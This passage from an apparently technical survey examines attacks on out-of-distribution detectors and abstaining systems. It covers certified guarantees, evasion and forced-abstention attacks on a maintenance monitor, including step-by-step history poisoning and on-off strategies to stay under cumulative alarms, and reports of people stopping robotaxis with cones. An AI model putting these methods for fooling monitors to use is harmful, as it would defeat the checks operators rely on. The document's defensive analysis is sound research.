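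A guaranteed AUROC limits the evasion rate only if it is very high. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, and a share a of altered novel images gets through. Each of those images scores below at most 95% of familiar ones, so AUROC is at most 1 − 0.05a, and therefore

a ≤ (1 − guaranteed AUROC) / 0.05

For the house-number model, this limits evasion to 54% for altered CIFAR-100 images, 22% for classroom images and 4% for noise. A guaranteed AUROC of 95% or less gives no limit. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 model has no useful guarantee for any of the three sets of real photographs.

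### ProoD: a separate network for the proof

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the shallow classifier by giving the proof to a second network. Their method, ProoD, combines an ordinary deep classifier with a small discriminator that estimates the probability p(i|x) that an image is familiar. The probability of class y among K classes is

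p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x))

where p(y|x, i) comes from the classifier. If the discriminator considers an image novel, every class gets a probability close to 1/K, however confident the classifier is. Since p(y|x, i) can't exceed 1, only the discriminator needs a bound:

highest confidence ≤ ((K − 1)/K) · max p(i|x′) + 1/K

The maximum covers every image x′ within the budget. If the tiny network above were the discriminator for a ten-class model, p(i|x′) could reach 0.67 and the confidence could be at most 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1, or about 0.70.

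On its own, the discriminator detects ordinary novel images poorly and tends to give familiar ones low probabilities too. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant to its logit. They used 3 for CIFAR-10. In the tiny network, that constant would raise the highest logit from 0.7 to 3.7 and the limit on confidence from 0.70 to 0.98, so the proof could no longer rule out an attack at a threshold of 0.9. A larger constant improves detection of unaltered images but weakens the guarantee.

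With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a budget of 0.01, ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, the same as an ordinary model's. The table shows the results for novel images. The last column applies the formula from the evasion experiments, a ≥ 1 − AUROC/0.95, to the AUROC under attack.

| Novel images | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC | Evasion rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 51% |
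| House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 43% |
| Classrooms | 100.0% | 59.7% | 58.3% | 37% |
| Smooth noise | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 59% |

The guaranteed AUROC is within 1.4 points of what the attacks achieved, so a better attack could lower it by at most that much. But the existing attacks already get about a third to three fifths of the altered images past detection. The guarantees were weaker with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data (9.0% to 22.5%) and stronger for larger photographs of animals (52.7% to 67.4%).

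These proofs are still valuable because tests can be badly wrong. Meinke and colleagues attacked retrained versions of ATOM with hundreds of steps from several starting points, because training can leave the gradient around a novel image at exactly zero. ATOM's AUROC fell to between 20% and 24% on the three sets of photographs, which means an evasion rate of at least 75%. ATOM's developers had reported a rate of 20.6% with a budget three times as large. The retraining used a different network and different outliers, but Meinke and colleagues found that the original models did even worse.

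### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing, the method of noisy copies that Kopetzki and colleagues used, works with any architecture. In this version it averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. If the top class has an average probability p above 1/2, it remains the top class for any change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so the attacker can use the allowed length on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

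*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.12 and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if every copy were assigned to the same class, the test could only show that p is above about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.38. Spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image, a change of that size is less than two colour levels per value. ROSS (*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*) uses 25 copies, for which the same calculation would give less than half a level.

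A stable label doesn't stop the confidence from rising, so Franco and colleagues also derived an upper limit for the smoothed model's confidence within the radius R:

highest confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

For p = 0.6 the limit is 0.80. Above about 0.66 it exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

The detector DISTRO adds to ProoD a diffusion model that removes noise from images. The DISTRO paper reports a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 for changes of limited length, but this isn't a worst-case guarantee because two scoring choices favor the detector. First, every image with p of 1/2 or less gets a score of zero because the theorem doesn't cover it. Zero is the best possible score for a novel image, but an attacker might still raise the confidence. Second, familiar images are scored by their upper limits.

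For changes limited per pixel, DISTRO uses ProoD's proof and has the same guaranteed AUROC, about 59.5%. Under attack, however, DISTRO scored 83.2% and ProoD 64.2%. The denoiser may provide real protection, but Franco and colleagues say that its randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. They also report a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% for a retrained ATOM but an AUROC of 62.8% under attack, which can't be right because no attack can push AUROC below a valid guarantee.

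GOOD's proof limits the evasion rate on CIFAR-10 to an average of 72% across eight novel datasets, and ProoD's proof gives no limit. Two of the eight datasets were random noise, which is easy to certify. If GOOD rejected all the noise, the average limit for the other six would be 97%.

### Which attack each proof covers

GOOD and ProoD restrict evasion by setting an upper limit on confidence around novel inputs. A proof that restricts triggering would have to set a lower limit on the score around familiar inputs, which interval bound propagation can supply. If the input (0.5, 0.5) to the tiny network were familiar and the detector accepted any logit above −0.5, the lower bound of −0.2 would rule out triggering.

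Meinke and colleagues deliberately left this out. They argue that a familiar image with an unusual alteration should perhaps be rejected, and that robustness around familiar inputs reduces accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for a model with certified labels at a budget of 2/255, compared with 90.1% for GOOD at a slightly larger budget.

A detector that resists evasion can be extremely easy to trigger. Franco and colleagues found that ATOM's accuracy on familiar images fell to zero at a budget of 2/255. They explain that any slight change to an image activates its "outlier" class. Random noise had the same effect.

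*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme observations. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a certificate for WARDEN, a detector that updates itself from the inputs it receives. The certificate guarantees a limit on how many familiar inputs WARDEN wrongly flags, wherever an attacker places outliers in the input stream.

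In tests of this certificate, the attacker moved each outlier part of the way towards the nearest familiar example, measured in the model's features. The average false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.8%, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. Outliers moved three quarters of the way may barely be novel any more, but the loss at one quarter is already severe. These results don't violate the certificate, because it doesn't cover evasion. It also assumes that the attacker can't alter the familiar inputs.

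| Certificate | What it limits | Evasion | Triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD and ProoD | Confidence around novel inputs | yes | no |
| Smoothed detector decisions, as tested by Kopetzki and colleagues | Changes to the decision on either kind of input | yes | yes |
| WARDEN | False alarms when an attacker places outliers in the stream | no | only through those outliers |

An operator could also accept each input only with a proof that the whole range around it scores above the threshold. An altered novel input would then pass only if the original would have passed too. But every failed proof sends an input to the fallback, and Lorenz and colleagues exploited this weakness with their backdoor attack on certifiers.

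### How the theory of abstention counts errors

Other proofs concern how much a system gains from being allowed to abstain. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) defines two errors. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter to make the system give a wrong label. If the attacker only makes the system abstain, that counts as neither error.

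They analyse a classifier that abstains whenever an input lies within a distance m of the boundary between two labels. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary is less than t, with negative distances for inputs on the wrong side. For an attack of size ε,

natural error = F(m) and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − m)

Suppose ε is 8 colour levels, and F is 2% at 0 levels, 25% at 4, 60% at 8, 85% at 12 and 95% at 16. An attacker can also move an input up to 8 levels closer to the boundary, and so can leave a share F(m + ε) of inputs without a correct answer. The last column gives this share, which Laidlaw and Feizi don't count.

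| Distance m | Natural error | Adversarial error, at most | Inputs an attacker can leave without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 levels | 25% | 25% | 85% |
| 8 levels | 60% | 2% | 95% |

The strictest rule has almost no adversarial error, but an attacker who wants the system to stop answering would prefer that rule to the others.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that the trade-off between the first two errors doesn't depend on how the system chooses when to abstain. They assume two classes with known distributions and a fixed boundary between the labels. If the system abstains on a larger region, natural error rises by

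p₀ ∫ f₀(x) dx + p₁ ∫ f₁(x) dx

where p₀ and p₁ are the frequencies of the classes, f₀ and f₁ are their distributions, and each integral covers the part of the added region where the system used to label that class correctly. Adversarial error falls by a similar amount, computed from the distributions of attacked inputs on the wrong side of the boundary.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, which always count abstention as an error on normal inputs and never on attacked ones. Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. If a forced abstention counted as much as a wrong label, abstaining more often could never reduce the error under attack.

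### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacks on the label is not much easier than resisting them. Suppose a system labels a normal image x correctly, and for any altered version within a distance ε it either gives the correct label or abstains. It is then possible to build a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

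1. The attacker changes x into x′, at most ε/2 away.
2. The new classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for any image that the original system accepts. At least one exists, because x itself qualifies.
3. Call the image it finds x″. Its distance from x is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the system's label for it is correct.

The search is generally far too slow to use, but the argument can be used to check published claims. If a detector seems to resist attacks of 8/255, its developers have implicitly claimed that a classifier can resist attacks of 4/255. If no known classifier comes close to that, the test of the detector was probably too weak.

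The reduction allows the system to abstain on every altered image, so it doesn't address triggering. A system that also resisted triggering would have to accept and correctly label every altered version within ε. That would make it a robust classifier at the full distance, which is harder still to build. The reduction doesn't rule out reliable rejection of novel inputs, because they have no correct label to recover. GOOD's strong guarantees for house numbers are therefore consistent with the reduction.

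### Guarantees without a budget

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped the limit on changes and let the attacker choose any test inputs. Their method receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs all at once. It looks for a rule that fits the training data but disagrees with its classifier on many test inputs, rejects the inputs where they disagree, and repeats. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of test inputs that it accepts and mislabels, and the share of unaltered familiar inputs that it rejects, are both at most about

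√(d/n)

The VC dimension d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the formula gives 1%. The proof assumes that one of the rules labels every input correctly. The bound is useless when d is larger than n, as it often is for neural networks. The bound covers familiar inputs that the attacker leaves alone, but the method may reject altered ones without penalty.

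The same rule appears in work on inputs that arrive one at a time. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, builds on a 2023 model by Goel, Hanneke and colleagues and corrects some of its proofs. In each round, an attacker either inserts an input or lets an ordinary one through. The system answers or abstains, then learns the correct label, but never learns who chose the input. Its total error is

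(number of wrong answers) + (number of abstentions on ordinary inputs)

Suppose the correct label is 1 above some unknown cutoff and 0 below it. If the system has seen a 0 at 0.3 and a 1 at 0.6, it abstains between those values and answers elsewhere. Its answers are never wrong, and each label it learns inside the gap makes the gap smaller. After t ordinary inputs, the next one falls in the gap with a probability of at most 2/(t + 1), so on average the system abstains on fewer than 20 of the first 10,000 ordinary inputs. Inputs inserted by an attacker can only narrow the gap.

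But the attacker can insert inputs just above 0.3, each slightly higher than the last. If the cutoff is above them all, the system abstains on every one and the gap barely shrinks. These abstentions don't count in the model, so its guarantee doesn't limit a human reviewer's workload.

### People who alter their own data

*When In Doubt, Abstain*, the 2025 model of people who manipulate their data, assumes a different motive. A person with true features x presents features z, and gains

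f(z) · r(z) − γ · distance(z, x)

The classifier's decision f(z) is 1 if favourable, r(z) is 1 if the system doesn't abstain, and γ sets the cost of manipulation. Optimal abstention provably never hurts the decision-maker, because the best choice can't be worse than never abstaining, which is one of the available choices.

In one worked example, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, people above zero deserve a favourable decision, and changing a score carries a penalty of γ times the squared distance moved. With γ = 1, a person will move by up to one point. If the system never abstains, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and gets a favourable decision, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong. If an abstention counts as 0.2 of a wrong decision, the best rule is to abstain on scores between −1 and 1. People below zero then gain nothing by moving, and the decision-maker's average loss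 falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

Deserving people with true scores between 0 and 1 now have to manipulate their data too, because the system would abstain on those scores. Nobody in the model gains from an abstention, so nobody tries to cause one.

### Inputs and changes outside the proofs

A certificate applies to one input and one budget. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that GOOD's guarantees extend surprisingly well to larger budgets than those used in training, but each budget needs its own calculation. At a budget of 0.01, a CIFAR-10 certificate covers changes of two or three colour levels, while most attacks in the earlier experiments used eight.

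The percentages apply only to the novel datasets tested. For digits, GOOD's guaranteed AUROC was 99.4% against photographs but 3.3% against letters, so a good result on one kind of novel input doesn't carry over to another. Meinke and colleagues also prove, without relying on a test set, that ProoD's confidence almost always falls towards 1/K as an image's values are multiplied by ever larger numbers. But valid image values can't exceed 1, so a real camera image can't be scaled up far enough for this to help much.

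These budgets also don't cover most physical changes. Turning a road sign slightly or casting a shadow on it changes many pixels by far more than 0.01. A sticker that covers 4 by 4 pixels of a colour image can change 48 values by up to 1 each, which gives a maximum Euclidean distance of about 6.9. That is 18 times the largest radius that Franco and colleagues could certify with 10,000 noisy copies in their tests.

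## A test of both attacks on an industrial maintenance monitor

Most of the experiments so far attack a detector on its own and leave out the people who handle its abstentions. *ConfGuard*, a preprint about industrial maintenance, measures evasion and triggering in the same system and estimates what the abstentions cost. Its monitor compares a model's estimate with the recent history of the same machine, not with the training data, so it is not strictly an out-of-distribution detector. But it serves the same purpose by deciding whether the system may act on the estimate or must call a human maintenance planner.

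### From sensor readings to a maintenance decision

A neural network reads a window of sensor data from an engine's most recent 30 operating cycles and estimates how many cycles remain before the engine fails, up to a cap of 125. The main tests use 10,196 windows from 100 test engines in C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines.

The system puts a margin of 27.9 cycles on either side of the estimate, wide enough to contain the true value about 90% of the time on clean data. If the lower end of this range is above 60 cycles, the engine needs no action. Under the rule as printed, the engine needs immediate maintenance when the upper end is below 25, which requires an estimate below −2.9. The monitor rejects estimates that low, so no hidden attack could cause a false alarm under this rule, yet the paper reports many. Its results are consistent with a rule that calls for immediate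 maintenance when the *lower* end is below 25, meaning an estimate below about 53. The worked examples below use that version.

An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can try to trigger a false alarm on a healthy engine or prevent action on a failing one. According to *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), unnecessary aircraft maintenance wastes flight time and labour, while delayed maintenance could lead to deaths. The attacker needs access to the sensor data, for example through a device attached to the aircraft's internal data network. Falsifying a few sensors may be enough, since Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) found in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* that doing so strongly distorted estimates of remaining life on C-MAPSS.

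### A score built on the engine's own history

The monitor relies on the physical rule that an engine's remaining life never rises, and that it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. An estimate that breaks this rule by a wide margin is probably wrong.

To apply the rule, the monitor keeps the last k estimates that it accepted for the engine. If it accepted an estimate fᵢ some jᵢ cycles ago, the engine should now have about fᵢ − jᵢ cycles left. The median of these values is the lower reference, A_low. The upper reference, A_high, is computed in the same way, except that estimates near the cap don't lose jᵢ, because a healthy engine can stay at the cap for a long time. The monitor then measures how badly the new estimate f(x) breaks the rule:

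v(x) = max( 27.9 − f(x), A_low − f(x), f(x) − A_high, 0 )

The first term grows when the range around the estimate extends below zero, the second when the estimate has fallen too fast, and the third when the estimate has risen. A high v(x) indicates a problem, so the detector score as defined earlier is S(x) = −v(x). The monitor abstains when the first term exceeds about 24 cycles or either of the other two exceeds about 20.

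Suppose k is 5 and the accepted estimates, from oldest to newest, are 84, 82, 83, 80 and 80. Carried forward to the present, they become 79, 78, 80, 78 and 79, with a median of 79. Without an attack, a new estimate of 77 gives a violation of 2 and passes. If an attacker lowers the estimate to 62, the violation is 17, which also passes but leads only to an inspection. Lowering it to 50 would lead to immediate maintenance if the estimate passed, but the violation is then 29 and the monitor calls a human.

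Only accepted estimates enter the history, so an attack that the monitor catches can't corrupt it.

### Calibrating on whole engines

The usual threshold, which cuts off the worst 5% of clean scores, does not work here. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and the monitor leaves rejected windows out of its history, so it compares the next windows with an older reference and may reject them too. With k = 5, thresholds set this way for a 5% rate rejected 14.0% of clean test windows.

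The developers therefore multiply those thresholds by a factor λ of at least 1 and choose λ using whole engine histories. For each of m clean engines, they run the monitor from start to finish and record Lᵢ, the share of windows on which it abstains. (Strictly, Lᵢ is the largest share at that λ or any higher one.) They then pick the smallest λ for which

(L₁ + … + L_m + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ

where ρ is the abstention rate that the operator will tolerate. With 50 engines and ρ = 5%, the shares may add up to at most 0.05 × 51 − 1 = 1.55, or 3.1% per engine. A new clean engine will then have an expected abstention rate of at most 5%, provided it comes from the same population as the calibration engines. The method needs at least 19 engines for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

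With k = 30, the setting in the main tests, the monitor abstained on 2.7% of clean windows. The guarantee is an average over engines, but the monitor rejected 7.6% of the windows from the engine at the 90th percentile.

### Evasion with a single altered window

The first attacker controls one window, preceded by a clean history, and tries to cause a wrong decision without making the monitor abstain. Against a simpler monitor that only checks whether the range extends too far below zero, the attacker could cause false alarms on 52.9% of healthy windows (those with more than 60 cycles left). The history-based monitor reduced this to 4.6%. It also reduced undetected attacks that prevent maintenance on failing engines from 15.1% to zero.

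These rates are exact, which is unusual for an evasion test. The accepted estimates form one unbroken range, so the attacker's best choice is always one end of it, and the developers didn't need to search for it. They assumed, though, that the attacker can move any estimate by up to 65 cycles. This is realistic for false alarms, since PGD could lower the typical estimate by 67 cycles. But PGD could raise it by only 8.8 cycles, so the 15.1% rate probably overstates the danger to failing engines.

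The table compares the monitor with other defences. The fixed attack adds the same pattern to every window, and the adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence and is designed to stay below its threshold.

| Defence | Clean windows rejected | False alarms, fixed attack | False alarms, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Adversarial training | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
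| Rejecting uncertain estimates | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| History-based monitor | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The results for the Mahalanobis detector show again that testing with a fixed attack is of little value. The detector caught every altered window until the attacker took it into account, and then it missed changes that moved the typical estimate by 54 cycles. Its 50.4% figure comes from a search on 1,000 healthy windows, and a better search could raise that figure.

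The monitor did less well on real data. For a compressor unit on the Porto metro, it cut hidden false alarms from 99.8% to 10.4% of healthy windows, but an attacker could still prevent maintenance on 18.3% of failing windows. It also rejected 7.5% of clean windows against a target of 5%. The data contained only two failure histories, too few for the guarantee to apply.

### Dragging the history step by step

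An attacker with lasting access can do much better by changing the history. Each altered estimate that passes becomes part of the reference for the next one, so the attacker can lower the estimate a little, wait for the reference to drop, and lower the estimate again.

The persistent attacker altered every window once the engine started to wear. It caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor detected none of the attacks before the first harmful decision. The false-alarm rate rose to 84.8% with k = 10 and 86.8% with k = 5, because shorter histories are easier to shift. These rates are upper bounds, because the attacker could choose any estimate that a permitted change to the sensors could produce, without having to find that change.

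The monitor slows the attack down. The developers calculate that an engine at the cap needs at least about 3.4 windows to reach a false alarm. The median should slow the attack further, since the attacker has to replace about half of the history before the reference shifts. For an engine whose last 30 estimates were all 125, the first false alarm would come at the eighteenth altered window, by the formulas above. An operator who checks the engine in that time could stop the attack, but the monitor wouldn't prompt the check.

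This also changes the comparison with the Mahalanobis detector, which keeps no history that an attacker could shift. Its 50.4% and the monitor's 63.8% come from different attacks, so they can't be ranked. But the 4.6% isn't a good enough reason to choose the monitor if an attacker might control the operator's sensors for weeks.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai had already exploited this weakness in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). They attacked detectors that retrain themselves only on recent data that raised no alarm. By gradually shifting a sensor's readings, an attacker could train such a detector to accept a planned attack, such as reporting a low water level in a tank that is about to overflow.

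What limits the drift is data that the attacker can't touch. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that flags anything too far from the average of recent data. If the attacker supplies a share ν of that data, the average moves, in expectation, by at most

ν / (1 − ν)

times the distance at which the detector raises an alarm. A share of 5% moves it by about 0.05 of that distance and a share of 50% by the full distance. As ν approaches 1 the limit disappears, and the persistent attacker in *ConfGuard* supplies every window after wear begins. The monitor uses medians rather than averages, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly, but the same reasoning suggests a remedy.

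The developers tried one such remedy, updating the reference only when a human inspects the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than with no inspections, because the reference was too old to follow the engine closely. Frequent inspections help somewhat, but they require labour that automated maintenance is meant to save.

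### Forcing the monitor to abstain

To trigger the monitor, the attacker changes the sensor readings to make the violation as large as possible. On the simulated engines, this forced the monitor to abstain on 96.1% of queries with k = 30 and 98.8% with k = 5.

The same inequality governs both attacks. Let m be how far the clean estimate is above the reference, and τ the tolerance of about 20 cycles. An attack that lowers the estimate by Δ stays hidden if Δ ≤ m + τ and forces an abstention if Δ > m + τ. In the earlier example, the clean estimate of 77 was 2 below the reference, so m is −2 and any drop of more than 18 cycles triggers the fallback. An attacker can lower the typical estimate by 67 cycles, which leaves plenty of room.

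A smaller tolerance would therefore make triggering even easier, and does little to stop a persistent evasion attack. With k = 5, raising the clean abstention target from 5% to 20% cut the tolerance from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles, but the persistent attacker's success rate fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%. The added cost of human review rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

The calibration guarantee offers no protection against attack because it covers only clean engines that resemble the calibration engines. An attacker who chooses the sensor readings isn't drawing them from that population, so the rate can be below 5% on clean engines and 96% under attack.

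The developers estimate the cost of the attack by charging $45 for each abstention, which is half an hour of a maintenance planner's time at $90 an hour. Under attack, the system abstains on 96.1% of queries, so abstentions cost about $43 per decision. Without an attack, the system costs $6.90 per decision, of which $3.60 pays for abstentions and the rest for unnecessary maintenance. These clean queries come from engines that have started to wear, where the abstention rate is 8% rather than 2.7%. For 100 decisions a day, the attack would increase the planners' work from about 4 hours to 48.

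The $43 labour estimate depends on an assumed wage and review time, and could be too high or too low. A few abstentions in a row on one engine concern largely the same data, so a planner could probably deal with them in one review, which would lower the labour cost. But the estimate leaves out the cost of delay. The developers price a missed engine failure at $50,000, so if the backlog caused one more missed failure in every 1,000 decisions, it would add $50 per decision, more than the labour.

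### Can an operator spot the attack?

*ConfGuard* acknowledges that it has no defence against forced abstention, but argues that the attack is easy to notice. Clean engines have a known abstention rate, so a much higher rate across the fleet is evidence of an attack. The paper proposes a statistical test for this and a cap on how many cases each engine may send to a human, but evaluates neither.

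They are right about the attack they measured, since nobody would overlook a rise from 2.7% to 96%. But an attacker who targets one engine in a fleet of 100 is harder to spot, because the fleet's rate rises only from 2.7% to about 3.6%. A separate alarm for each engine would catch this, but any of the 100 alarms could go off by mistake.

A common way to build such an alarm is the cumulative sum, which Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse for sensor attacks. Applied to abstentions, it keeps a running total C for each engine and updates it after every window:

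C_new = max( 0, C_old + z − b )

z is 1 if the monitor abstained and 0 otherwise, and b is an allowance for normal abstentions. Suppose b is 0.1 and the alarm sounds when C exceeds 3. An attacker who triggers the fallback on 96% of windows raises C by about 0.86 per window and sets off the alarm after four windows. An attacker who alters only one window in 20 raises C by 0.9, then waits while it falls back to zero. The abstention rate on that engine rises from 2.7% to about 7.4%, nearly three times the normal workload, and the alarm may never sound. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes this on-off strategy against cumulative alarms in general.

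A lower allowance would catch this attacker but would also produce false alarms, because abstentions on clean inputs come in runs. Review workloads can vary widely even without an attack. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) measured the share of transactions that needed human review in three sets of financial data, with no simulated change in the inputs. In one set, the share averaged 46.0% but exceeded 50% in 40.8% of the periods tested.

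*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a sequential test that raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean data streams for each of four classifiers, without separate tuning. The paper doesn't prove that this rate stays low over longer periods than those tested. The test looks for changes in a classifier's inputs, and nobody has shown that it would catch an attacker who spaces out forced abstentions.

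So an alarm would probably stop a crude attack and force a careful attacker to do less damage. That is worthwhile and would help meet the EU AI Act's duty to detect and respond to attacks, but the operator would still have a queue of cases and no way to tell which are genuine.

### What happens to cases above the limit

A limit on escalations protects the reviewers' time, but the monitor still abstains on the cases above the limit, and some of those need human review. Suppose a fleet produces 1,000 windows a day and the monitor normally abstains on 27. The operator allows 50 reviews a day. An attacker who alters 100 windows forces about 96 abstentions, which join about 24 ordinary ones. If the operator picks 50 of these 120 cases at random, on average 14 of the 24 ordinary cases get no review.

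The effect of the limit depends on what the system does with the other 70 cases. If it acts on its own estimates, an attacker can use triggering to achieve evasion. The attacker first uses up the day's reviews, then sends a false estimate. The monitor rejects it, but the system acts on it anyway because no reviewer is available.

If the cases wait instead, the review of a failing engine may be delayed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a capacity limit for human review of AI output, carries unfinished work over to the next period and adds a separate route for cases above the limit. That route also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many cases use it. The delay also hides the attack's effects, because an operator with a long queue would learn late which abstentions were unnecessary. In the model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the correct answer to a deferred case becomes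 known only after an expert has dealt with it.

*ConfGuard* suggests a separate review limit for each engine. This works better when the attacker controls only a few engines, because abstentions on those engines can't crowd out abstentions on the others. But it leaves the engines under attack unprotected, because once one has used up its reviews, a genuine warning from it looks the same as the forced ones.

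A safer rule would treat repeated abstentions on one engine as a single urgent case. Someone would inspect the engine and check its sensors instead of reviewing each estimate, and the system would not act on estimates for that engine until the inspection was done. This would save labour without ignoring a real fault, and the inspection would give the monitor a reference that the attacker didn't supply. The rule would still take the engine out of automated maintenance for as long as the attack lasted, and an attacker who reached most of the fleet would create more inspections than the staff could carry out.

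## Evidence from the road: outsiders who make driverless cars stop

Outsiders have repeatedly made driverless cars stop on public roads, using little more than traffic cones or their own bodies. A triggering attack on a car would aim for the same result. None of the accounts below attributes the stop to an out-of-distribution detector, so they don't show whether anyone has attacked one in a deployed product.

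### The traffic cones of 2023

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how a traffic cone on the hood disables a robotaxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group wanted to draw attention to a state commission's upcoming vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, the two companies running robotaxis in San Francisco, could expand.

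A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on the night of 8 July as they stopped one Waymo and two Cruise cars. On their busiest night that week, they had stopped about ten, sometimes the same car more than once. They tried to avoid cars with passengers but couldn't always see through the dark windows, and one woman shouted at them from inside a Waymo.

According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a car with a cone on its hood flashed its orange side lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) says that rebooting the system could also free the car. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a technician had to come and reset the car. The activists told Mission Local that company crews could arrive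 within ten minutes.

Waymo called the protests vandalism and said it would notify the police, who had not yet said whether placing the cones was a crime. The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August. Later that month, Cruise said incidents had fallen significantly, but neither company had disclosed how many cars the protesters had stopped since the vote.

KQED reports that neither company answered questions about why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said that the protesters misunderstood how the cars operate. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the cars are programmed to treat cones as no-go zones and also that the cones block their cameras.

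These explanations involve different parts of the system. In the first, the car recognizes a familiar object and follows a rule about it. In the second, it loses part of its view. A cone on the hood is unusual, so a detector could also have rejected the camera image as novel, but no account here suggests that.

### Crowds and harassment

People have also stopped the cars by standing in the way. In *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*, Wang (2025) reported in September that a late-night crowd had surrounded a Waymo in the Marina District and that several men had climbed on top of it. Police cleared a path and the car drove on, empty and without visible damage. At one point three Waymos were stalled. Police did not confirm any arrests.

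In January 2026, a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo carrying three passengers and punched its windows for about six minutes. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which draws on a New York Times article, reports that the passengers called Waymo's support line but had no way to override the car. When onlookers distracted the man and he stepped back, the car drove off by itself, before police arrived.

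The Chinese-language World Journal reported in *Waymo自動駕駛計程車遇抗議人士就停住 受困乘客驚慌* that the support staff had told the passengers Waymo does not manually direct a car away while someone is standing beside it. A spokesperson said that Waymo regretted the incident and that such cases were rare. The policy protects people outside the car, but it also lets an attacker keep the car in place by staying next to it.

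SFist describes a second case, in Los Angeles, where five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, banged on its windows and tried to open its doors. The passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because the car's cameras were recording everything.

### Thirty stops in Denver

The most persistent case began in September 2026, when Waymo started its service in Denver. A man stopped his own car in front of Waymos, put cones around them and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator told police about 30 recorded incidents involving the same suspect. He sometimes left the cones behind, so the car remained boxed in.

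Waymo had to take the cars out of service for cleaning, which cost about $2,000 in total, or roughly $67 per incident. It reported seven of the incidents to police and sought criminal charges. The district attorney's office declined at first because it saw no damage and therefore no crime. Tangermann reports that the office later began collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop the man. Stumpf writes in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that it was still unclear on 3 December whether police could charge him.

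The man's motive is unknown, but Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) notes that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. If he was trying to hurt a competitor, his method cost very little.

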